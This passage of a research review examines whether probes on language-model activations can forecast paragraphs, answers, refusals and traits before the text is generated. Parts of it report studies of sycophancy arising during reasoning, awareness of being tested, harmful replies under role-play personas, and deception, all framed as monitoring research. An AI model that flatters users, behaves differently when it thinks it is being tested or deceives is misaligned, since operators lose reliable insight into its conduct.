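The study's central assumption, the decodability hypothesis, is that a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if a decoder can recover information about content at that scale from the activations before the model generates it. Researchers can then test for planning without assuming how the model does it. But Pochinkov and colleagues point out that a strong enough decoder may infer a plan from correlations when the model has none, and that a decoder's failure doesn't prove there is no plan.

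### Two decoders

The paragraphs came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. To get varied text, the team had a larger model turn passages from educational web pages into writing requests, each with a title, a few topics to cover and a rough length. Llama answered up to a million of these requests, and splitting its answers at blank lines gave about ten million paragraphs.

Continuation ParaScope transplants activations and needs no training:

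1. The researchers run the model on the request and the answer up to a blank line, and save the residual stream at that position for every layer.
2. They give a fresh copy of the model an almost empty text, which consists of a start-of-text marker and a blank line.
3. They overwrite the copy's residual stream at its blank line with the saved one.
4. The copy writes up to 128 tokens.

The copy has never received the request or the earlier paragraphs, so if it writes about migraines, the topic must have come through the transplanted activations, which every new token can attend to. But the last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token, so the copy will usually begin with the word the original model was about to write.

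TAE ParaScope uses a text autoencoder called SONAR. SONAR's encoder compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder writes the passage back out from that vector. Pochinkov and colleagues encoded the real next paragraph and trained a linear map to predict its vector from the activations at the blank line. As input they used everything that the attention and MLP parts of the last 12 layers (of 28) add to the residual stream. They rescaled each entry a_i by its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, then applied the map:

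z_i = (a_i − μ_i) / σ_i

v = Wz + b

SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector v into prose. The linear map is large: z has 73,728 entries (24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each), and W has about 75 million weights, which the team trained on 100,000 examples. Replacing the linear map with a neural network did not give appreciably better results.

### Baselines and scores

The team compared each decoded paragraph with the one the model had written. For the main score, an embedding model turned the two texts into vectors u and v, and the team computed their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. GPT-4o-mini also graded how well the subjects and details matched.

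The experiment uses four kinds of baseline. In the blank-context baseline, the model continues the almost empty text without a transplant, so its output could be about anything. The revealed-token baselines add the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph to that text. In regeneration, the model gets the request and all the preceding text and writes the paragraph again. Auto-decoding encodes the real paragraph with SONAR and decodes it again, which shows how much SONAR itself loses.

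| | Cosine similarity | Related field or closer | Some shared detail | Shared supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| 5 revealed tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| 10 revealed tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
| Auto-decoding | 0.94 | – | – | – |

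(A dash marks a score that the paper shows only in a chart.)

Both decoders clearly beat the blank context, and Pochinkov and colleagues describe them as comparable to revealing about five tokens of the upcoming text. But the transplant's score fell to 0.33 when measured with a different embedding model, compared with 0.44 for five revealed tokens.

The subject grades are lenient. A paragraph on history counts as related to one on archaeology, so the linear map's 76% doesn't mean that it found the right subject three times out of four. The details are much less accurate. One of the real paragraphs described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a conference with placeholders for the year, the place and the field. Another real paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The transplant's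 version began with the same five words but was about nothingness.

These errors fit how the two decoders work. A linear map trained to minimise squared error predicts something close to the average of all plausible next paragraphs. That average keeps their shared topic but loses names and dates, which vary from one paragraph to another. The transplant passes on the model's own next word and general direction, but the copy makes up whatever the transplanted activations don't supply.

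The team also tried to forecast whole documents. They had a larger Llama model summarise each answer as a short outline, and trained a linear map to predict the outline's SONAR vector from the activations at the end of the request. Only 54% of the decoded outlines had at least a moderate subject match, and only 24% shared even minimal detail. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, came out as "small-scale dinosaurs". One about student loans became a list that repeated "Increased Expenditure".

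Pochinkov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model either doesn't plan whole documents or doesn't encode such plans linearly. But the request already contained the title and the topics, so anyone who had read it could have written a better outline. The model must also use that information when it writes, but it may leave the information at the request's tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. A decoder that reads one position would then miss most of it.

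### What the preceding text already gives away

The same problem affects the paragraph scores. The activations at a blank line come after the model has processed the request and every earlier paragraph, so they encode the topic whether or not the model has computed anything about the next paragraph. Most of the documents presumably keep to one subject, so a predictor that only repeated the title would usually name the same field or a related one, and would probably beat the linear map's 76%.

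The revealed-token baselines can't settle this, because they hide the preceding text and show part of the upcoming text. A model given only five tokens, such as "In the meantime, startups", lacks the context to determine what the document is about. The decoders have information about the preceding text but aren't shown any of the upcoming tokens. Similar scores therefore don't mean that the model looks five tokens ahead.

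Regeneration, which scores 0.82, comes closer to a text-only predictor because its only input is the preceding text. It isn't strictly text-only, since the model recomputes its activations. Still, its score shows that the text contains far more information about the next paragraph than either decoder recovers. This is expected, because the activations are computed from that text.

The study has no text-only baseline, though a fair one would have been easy to build. The team could have encoded the request and the preceding paragraph with SONAR, trained the same kind of linear map on the same 100,000 examples, and measured how close its output came to the next paragraph. If that map also scored 0.55, the continuity of the topic would be enough to explain the decoder's success. Pochinkov and colleagues argue that a spurious result is less likely because two very different decoders both succeed.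 This helps guard against flaws in either method, but both decoders read the same activations and would benefit from the topic of the preceding text.

### Two topics in one prompt

Two further experiments used documents that change topic, which seems to avoid the problem. Both used the transplant on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers.

One experiment tested which layers hold information about the next paragraph. The prompt requested a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers saved the activations at the blank line from both versions, built hybrids with the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other, and checked which topic the copy of the model wrote about. Moving the switching point within the first 25 layers changed the similarity to the two topics by less than 0.05, while moving it between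 layers 25 and 35 changed the similarity by 0.15 to 0.25. The similarity jumped by about another 0.1 at the last layer, which the team attributes to the first word. The experiment used only one pair of topics.

In the other experiment, the team looked for the token at which the next topic appears. In one example, the text moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. The team transplanted activations from each of the ten tokens before and after the paragraph break, generated 64 continuations per position and compared them with the real second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The last figure is not a forecast, because some of the second paragraph already exists by then. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model plans little in advance and forms or refines its plan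 when it processes the blank line.

The jump rules out the explanation that the decoder only picked up the topic of the recent text, because it would then have carried on about blockchain at the break. But the prompt had named both topics and their order from the start, so a person who had read only the text would also expect Mayan architecture after the blank line. The experiment therefore doesn't replace a text-only baseline. It shows when the second topic becomes prominent in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model has worked out anything the prompt doesn't state.

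The low scores before the break are also ambiguous. The transplant makes the copy continue from where the saved activation left off, so an activation from the middle of a sentence about blockchain leads to more text about blockchain. That activation could still contain information about the later paragraph that doesn't affect the next few words.

To test whether the blank line itself triggers the switch, the team inserted one away from the real paragraph break. When it came five tokens early, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens at that position. When it came five tokens late, the similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.62 at the real break. An early blank line can therefore trigger the switch to the next topic, but the effect varied widely from token to token, and the team does not consider it a general rule.

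Unlike the genre study, ParaScopes predicts a paragraph before the model writes it, as a forecasting tool should. But the transplant runs the full model for up to 128 tokens, so an operator could just as well let the model write the real paragraph and hold it back for inspection. The linear map takes less compute, needing only one matrix multiplication and SONAR's decoder. Neither method comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, and the paper doesn't test whether repeated transplants reproduce the spread of paragraphs the model might write. The main scores also come from one small model, although the goal of the original agenda was predictors that carry over to other models.

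### Future Lens and the dispute over planning

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) had already used transplanted activations to predict upcoming text. It took a single activation from GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and tried to predict the tokens after the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the activation at "in" is used to predict "New", but it might also contain information about "York". The paper tested linear predictors and transplants into an unrelated prompt on 1,000 positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

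| Method | 1 token after the next | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The trained prompt was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that uses only word-pair frequencies. But at longer distances, the transplant results don't measure prediction from the transplanted activation alone, since the model also receives the real tokens in between. This probably explains why the fixed prompt improves with distance while the linear map gets worse.

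Predictions like these raised the question of why a model trained to predict the next token would store information about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes some features because they will help later, even though they are useless for the current token. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the model computes only features that help with the current token, and these happen to be useful later too.

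To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. In ordinary training, an error at token 50 also adjusts what the model computes at token 20, because token 50 attends to it. Myopic training blocks that adjustment, so the model has no incentive to prepare. They used GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, and measured the average log score for the next token, where lower is better:

| GPT-2 version | Log score |
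|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of having earlier tokens, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. On an artificial task that required preparing for later tokens, the ordinary model learned to pre-cache and the myopic one failed. Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

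Later evidence is mixed. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and found that myopic training worsened the log score from 2.53 to 3.29, a much bigger loss than in GPT-2. In Gemma 2, they found that features that mainly affect later tokens contributed less than other features to linear predictions of tokens up to five positions ahead. So a model can prepare for later tokens while a forecasting probe gets most of its information from other features. The distinction between breadcrumbs and plans doesn't matter for forecasting, because both predict equally well, but it matters a great deal for the decodability hypothesis, under which both would count as planning.

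Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject that hypothesis and cite Pochinkov's work as an example of the mistake. Their counterexample is a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but writing them takes no planning. They set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must shape the text leading up to it. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model that will write "accountant" needs to write "an" first rather than "a". Qwen-3 14B usually chooses the right article, and suppressing its features for the later word made the correct "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models met only the first condition. Changing the rhyme features changed the last word, but the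 rest of the line did not fit the new rhyme any better.

The line break in a rhyming couplet is also a close parallel to the paragraph break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word of a couplet's second line from the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The probes worked in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models took the rhyme from the rhyming word in the first line instead. The probes may have succeeded in these two models only because attention had copied the rhyme to the line break, where nothing used it. On ordinary text, the probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better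 than guessing from word frequencies.

The transplant in ParaScopes is also an intervention, but it doesn't answer this objection. It shows that the activation at the blank line can steer a model that has no other context. In the original document, the model can still attend to the request, so it might not need that activation.

Other studies have found more planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and question answering. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information compressed activations share, instead of using probes. It found that how far ahead the models planned depended on the task, and that the activations contained some information about correct continuations the model did not use.

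### A test on the path not taken

*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) presents a framework for studying those unused continuations. It separates three claims: that activations contain information about possible futures, that the model actively constructs this information, and that the information influences the model's choice. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. The decodability hypothesis concerns only the first.

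Sion's framework sets five requirements for even the claim about content. The researcher must define the target, measure before the output, show that the signal changes when the alternative changes, rule out that the probe reconstructed the answer from the prompt or the choice, and show that the probe can detect things known to be there. ParaScopes meets the first two requirements and partly meets the third with its two-topic experiment, but it falls short on the fourth.

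Sion tested the framework on small artificial worlds. In each, the prompt lists rules for moving from state to state, and the model must answer A or B to pick the branch with the better reward. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in 48 of 60 worlds with four steps per branch. The probe received the activation just before the answer and had to pick from six candidates the second state on the branch the model did not choose. A success required the right pick in both of two related worlds, so random guessing would succeed 1/36 of the time (0.028).

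Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and used the test set only once. On 293 pairs, the probe had a success rate of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations. Follow-up work on the development data suggested that the probe failed because it represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its name. With those vectors, it couldn't identify even states that the prompt named outright.

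So Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations at the place in the prompt where each candidate appears, and the probe got 0.688 of the pairs right. This score couldn't show that the activations contain anything specific to the rejected path. Only two states lie at the second step, one on each branch, so the rejected state can be found by identifying the chosen one and picking the other. A control that did this reached 0.818.

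Sion then redesigned the worlds so that the rejected branch forks, with one fork leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. A matched world swaps the two, while the model's choice and the candidates stay the same. The lines that differ come after the candidates in the prompt, and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the candidates' activations are bit-for-bit identical in both worlds. A decoder given only those activations and the choice must give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them, so it can't score above 0.5. Any decoder that reliably scores higher must be using the activation just before the answer.

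Sion also changed the statistical test to use accuracy per world, with 0.5 as chance. The original plan was to count the pairs with two right answers and compare their share with 0.25, the share expected from two independent coin flips. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time, even with no information about which world is which. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original test produced a false discovery every time.

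| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, identical candidate activations | 0.521 | 0.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, changed lines before the candidates | 0.703 | 0.5 |

The first two rows check that the probe works, and it passed both. The third row is the real test, and its score of 0.521 is not significantly above chance (p = 0.18). In the last row, the candidates' own activations can reflect the changed rules, so the higher score may not come only from what the model represents just before it answers.

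This result does not prove that the model ignores the rejected path. It is exploratory and comes from one model and one type of probe, and Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 groups of worlds would have had about a 35% chance of detecting an effect this small. It does show that much of an apparent success can disappear once a control removes the alternative explanations.

A forecaster needs to know the branch the model will take more than the one it rejects, and the results for the chosen branch are more promising. In the 26 groups where the candidates on the chosen branch also had identical activations, the probe identified the continuation with an accuracy of 0.712, while controls without the pre-answer activation stayed at exactly 0.5. Sion selected this subset after seeing the data, so the result needs a new test. Even if it holds up, the text alone is enough to make the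 prediction, since a short program that follows the printed rules would get every world right.

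## Predicting a model's behaviour before its first token

It is easier to check a forecast of a choice between a few outcomes, such as answering or refusing, than a forecast of a whole paragraph. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to forecast such choices from the prompt alone. They mainly tried to predict the answer a model gives after reasoning in text (chain of thought). If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the probe's prediction and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model reasons and answers as usual.

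In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, has to choose whether osteoclasts, a kind of bone cell, deposit bone (option A) or resorb it (option B). The model writes two sentences of explanation and then answers B. A reader can infer the answer once the explanation reaches "reabsorption", but the probe has to predict it earlier, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Explanation".

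The probe is a linear classifier on the output of layer 18 of 32. For each dataset, Ashok and May ran the model on up to 50,000 prompts for training and validation. A program extracted the model's final answer from each output, and that answer, right or wrong, served as the label, so no hand labelling was needed. They call the share of correct forecasts "consistency", to distinguish it from the accuracy of the model's answers.

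Ashok and May began with eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with each question cut down to the correct option and one wrong one. The probes beat guessing on all eight sets, but consistency was 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and much lower on medical entrance exams. A system that always relied on the probe would do badly on some datasets, so they needed a way to decide which forecasts to trust.

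### Conformal prediction

They used conformal prediction, which attaches an error guarantee to a classifier however good or bad the classifier is. Each item in a held-out validation set gets a score for how badly the classifier did on it, usually 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. For a new item, the method outputs the set of all labels whose score is no higher than a cut-off. For a 90% guarantee with n validation items, the cut-off is the validation score at rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

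The table shows ten invented validation items for a question with two options. Confidence is the higher of the two probabilities the probe assigns to the options.

| Item | Confidence | Forecast | Conformal score | Correct at this confidence or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | 0.02 | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 0.96 | Right | 0.04 | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 3 | 0.93 | Right | 0.07 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
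| 4 | 0.91 | Right | 0.09 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.88 | Right | 0.12 | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 6 | 0.82 | Wrong | 0.82 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 7 | 0.77 | Right | 0.23 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| 8 | 0.70 | Right | 0.30 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| 9 | 0.64 | Wrong | 0.64 | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| 10 | 0.55 | Right | 0.45 | 8 of 10 (80%) |

With ten items, 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 rounds up to 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, 0.82. A new item's set therefore contains every label with a probability of at least 0.18. If the probe gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12, the set contains only A. If it gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, the set contains both labels, so it gives no usable forecast.

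The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the validation items and the new item were equally likely to turn up in any order. Random draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but it fails under distribution shift. When it holds, the new item's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 11 scores. The set contains the true label unless that score is the highest, so the chance that it contains the label is 10/11, or about 91%.

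Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure that single-label sets are reliable, because it is an average over all items and a set with both labels always contains the true label. Suppose 80% of items get both labels and 20% get one. If half the single labels were wrong, the sets would still contain the true label in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of cases.

### The threshold rule

Ashok and May describe this method as background but use a simpler rule in their experiments. They choose the lowest threshold q for which

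(correct forecasts with confidence ≥ q) / (all forecasts with confidence ≥ q) ≥ α

on the validation set, with α = 0.9. The system then returns a forecast only if its confidence is at least q. If no threshold qualifies, the model always writes its own answer.

The last column of the table gives this ratio for each possible threshold. The ratio stays below 90% until the threshold reaches 0.88, where all five remaining forecasts are right, so q = 0.88. Coverage, the share of cases that get a forecast, is then 50%, and precision, the share of those forecasts that are right, is 100%. If the forecast for item 6 had also been right, nine of the ten forecasts would be correct, so the threshold would fall to 0.55 and coverage would rise to 100%.

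The paper says that its probes predict only when there is a provable guarantee on the error, but this rule provides no such guarantee. The rule picks a threshold because the forecasts above it did well on the validation set, and some of that success may be luck. For example, a useless probe might be right half the time at every level of confidence. Its most confident validation forecast would then have a 50% chance of being right, and whenever it was right, the rule would find a threshold with 100% precision. So slightly more than half the time, the system would start making forecasts, each with only a 50% chance of being right. The items in this example are exchangeable, so the guarantee fails even when exchangeability holds.

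The paper also uses α in two senses. In its conformal formulas, α is the permitted error rate, so α = 0.9 would guarantee a correct label only 10% of the time. In the threshold rule, α is the required precision.

With thousands of validation items and an informative probe, the selection effect should be small. Precision in the experiments was usually close to 90% or higher, though it fell to 84% on one task. A sounder procedure would choose the threshold on one part of the validation data and use the rest to calculate how low the true precision could plausibly be. This takes more data than the ten-item example suggests. Even if every forecast above the threshold is right, 29 are needed for 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 90%.

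### Savings on classification tasks

Ashok and May tested the system on 27 datasets by their count (they describe 26), covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. It cut the number of times the model had to run by 65% on average and by 4.7% in the worst case. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by at most 1.34 points.

A rise in accuracy is surprising because the probe was trained only to predict the model's answers. Ashok and May found that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong when the probe fails to predict it. If a question has only two options, a forecast that differs from a wrong answer is correct. Suppose the probe's forecast differs from the model's answer on 60 of 1,000 such questions, and the model is wrong on 35 of those 60. Replacing the model's answers with the forecasts corrects 35 answers and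 makes 25 wrong, so accuracy rises by one percentage point.

The losses are also small partly because few answers can change. If the system forecasts 65% of answers and 90% of those forecasts match the model's own answers, at most 6.5% of all answers can change, and some of those changes are improvements.

For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also trained and calibrated probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Savings averaged 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, savings were 68% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If a threshold chosen on familiar data is too lenient on new data, the system makes more forecasts and gets more of them wrong, which would explain the larger savings and larger losses. However, the 65% and 81% averages cover different datasets, so part of the gap may have another cause.

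### Refusals, format errors and low confidence

The same method can predict unwanted behaviour. Ashok and May prompted the model to think aloud about a question and then decline to answer if it was unanswerable, or to refuse a request if it was malicious. They also asked for answers in exactly three bullet points, or in JSON (a structured data format) with specified fields. In a further test, they used the probe to predict whether the model would be confident in its answer.

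| Forecast | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer, KnownUnknown questions | Over 15% | Over 90% |
| Declining to answer, SelfAware questions | Over 44% | Over 90% |
| Refusing a request, WildJailbreak prompts | Over 83% | Over 90% |
| Breaking the JSON format, three datasets | Over 8% on two, none on the third | At least 84% |
| Low confidence | Typically about 4% | High |

The high coverage on WildJailbreak is probably due in part to the prompts, which are either malicious or harmless by design. A classifier given only their wording might also predict many of the refusals.

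The confidence test was easier than real use would be, and coverage was still only about 4%. One version had the model state its confidence. The other used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words it wrote, and Ashok and May kept only the answers in the highest and lowest quarters. A deployed system would also produce answers in the middle half, so its cases would not be exchangeable with the validation items.

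Low coverage matters more when forecasts are meant to warn an operator than when they are meant to save compute. A case without a forecast takes no more compute than it would have anyway, but it tells the operator nothing. Ashok and May found that raising α had no effect up to a point, after which precision rose and coverage fell towards zero.

High precision doesn't guarantee useful warnings either. The rule's precision pools both outcomes, so it can mislead in the same way as accuracy when one outcome is rare. If 5% of answers break the required format, a probe that only ever predicts "no error" can be 95% precise without giving any warnings. An operator needs to know the precision and recall for errors specifically.

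Several other factors affected the forecasts:

- Longer outputs were harder to predict, but the correlation between length and consistency was only −0.06. The model's explanations were mostly short, so this says little about models that reason for thousands of tokens.
- Early layers did poorly. Whether middle or late layers did best depended on the dataset.
- Probes on the first quarter of a question were close to guessing, and consistency jumped at the final tokens.
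- Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough.
- Probes did better on larger models, in a comparison of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The probes could not predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, which is a harder problem than predicting which answer it will give.

### Asking for the answer at once

Instead of training a probe, an operator could tell the model to answer immediately without explaining. This takes about one forward pass, and the operator can apply the same threshold rule to the model's confidence, as measured by the probabilities of "A" and "B". Ashok and May compare their system only with full reasoning, so they don't show that the probe does better than asking for an immediate answer.

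*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It tests five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Like Li and Kim's grammaticality probes, its probes use the difference between two average activations. Here there is one average for each answer, taken just before the model starts reasoning. The table shows the results averaged over the five models.

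| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. In those combinations, an answer without reasoning would have predicted the final answer at least 80% of the time, with full coverage and no training. The highest rate of change was 52%, for Gemma 2 9B on the sports task.

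The probe does best on the two tasks where reasoning barely improves accuracy, so an operator could leave the reasoning out of those tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that on logical deduction the model works out its answer while reasoning, which leaves less for a probe to detect beforehand. This explanation fits the averages but not every model. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logic and still had the best logic probe, at 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, at 0.69. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, so many of its answers may have depended on random sampling, which no probe can predict.

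The informative cases are those where reasoning changes the answer. With two options, the immediate answer is then always the wrong forecast of the final one. A probe that predicted many of these cases correctly would be detecting something the immediate answer doesn't reveal, but neither study reports results for them separately.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer by adding it to the activations during reasoning. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. In one example, the model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they added the direction at every token of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the activation before the reasoning determines the answer. When they replaced the reasoning with a misleading explanation, more than half of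 the anachronism answers flipped in every model. A prediction made from the prompt therefore assumes that the model will reason as it usually does.

Some behaviour seems to develop mostly during the reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied sycophancy in four reasoning models, where it meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a science question that the model can usually answer correctly. Probes at the last token of the prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes at the sentence that tipped the model towards the wrong answer reached 73 to 78%. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy, but 68% is well above guessing, so sycophancy may be partly predictable from the prompt in some models.

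### Traits that come in degrees

Probes can also forecast properties of a reply that vary by degree, such as its length, warmth or harmfulness. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* used small neural networks as probes to forecast how many tokens a reply would contain and how many steps a solution to a maths problem would take. The forecasts correlated strongly with the true values in four chat models, and the correlation remained strong on a second dataset.

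The study also compared the probes' length forecasts with each model's own estimate, made before it wrote its answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the true lengths was close to zero for models without chat training and only slightly higher for most chat models. The probes did far better, but a text-only baseline would have been harder to beat. The models also always picked the most probable token, which removed the randomness that limits forecasts in ordinary use. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that models linearly encode how much output remains.

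Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that shows people which personality traits a chatbot will have under their instructions. For each trait, they had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions under instructions to show either the trait or its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a direction b. The trait score of a new set of instructions is a·b / ‖b‖, where a is the activation at the last token of the instructions.

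To test the scores, they had another model write 25 sets of instructions per trait, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variation (R²) in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

These figures measure how well the scores match the chatbot's instructions, not how the chatbot then behaved. A person who read "be extremely empathetic" in the instructions could also give a high empathy score. Karny and colleagues took the trait scores as the truth in a user study too, so the same problem affects their finding that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits of the chatbots they had designed. One direction per trait may also not be enough. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction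 for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted, and these instructions are meant to create a persona.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured actual behaviour. The study placed activations along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. It gave models 275 roles, had them answer a harmless question and then sent a harmful request. The position of the first reply's activations along this direction correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15 to 27% of the variation. This is a forecast because the activations are measured before the harmful request arrives, though they come from the previous reply rather than the end of the prompt. A person who knew the role might predict harmful replies better in some cases. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from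 the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

Not every trait is predictable this way. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a judge rated whether the model's response expressed awareness of being tested. This rating correlated only weakly with the score from the study's probe for detecting test prompts, with values below 0.19 in size at every layer of all six models, close to what random directions gave.

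*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026), the largest attempt so far, first predicts the activations of the reply and then its behaviour. The study had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 real user prompts four times each, and trained predictors to map a prompt's activations to the average activation over the answer. A neural network explained 87% of the variation between new prompts of the same kind, compared with 78% for a linear map. On a collection of prompts that provoke odd behaviour, the figures were 73% and 61%.

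To forecast behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on the activations of real answers and then applied them to the predicted activations. They compared the results with those of a probe that predicts behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. They added 1,596 of the odd prompts to the training data and tested on another 532. Another AI model provided the labels, which covered safety failures, content on self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of ability, plus a combined category for any of the target behaviours.

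The two-step forecast with the neural network beat the direct probe in all four groups, though the margin was small in some. The comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare behaviour because it accounts for precision at every level of recall. The two-step forecast may have done better because its first step can learn from half a million prompts without behaviour labels, while the direct probe can learn only from the 1,596 labelled prompts. Both methods start from activations, so this comparison can't replace one with a text-only baseline.

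He and Jiralerspong also forecast how much the four answers to a prompt would differ, which is relevant to the agenda's requirement to state uncertainty. For their simplest model of this spread, the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was 0.83 on the ordinary prompts and 0.61 on the odd ones. The model overestimated the average variance by 53% on the ordinary prompts and 96% on the odd ones.

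## Predicting whether an answer will be correct

A researcher can check a prediction of a model's behaviour from its output alone, but needs to know the true answer to check a prediction of correctness. For example, when Mistral-7B gives 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, the researcher has to look up the true year, 1882, to mark the answer wrong. Training a correctness probe therefore requires an answer key, and answer keys contain errors. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) lists 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who was born in 1879. In *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik et al., 2025), GPT-4o mini graded solutions to maths problems, and human graders disagreed with it on 5 to 9% of them.

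Ashok and May found that their probes did little better than chance at predicting which multiple-choice questions a model would get wrong. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognize it. But a probe could also use signs in the activations that the question is hard or that the model is uncertain, even if the activations don't encode the right answer. Several other studies have found such signs.

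### Why one study found no signal

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters open-ended trivia questions. Like Li and Kim's, their probe is the difference between two average activations, in this case the average for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. On new trivia questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83.

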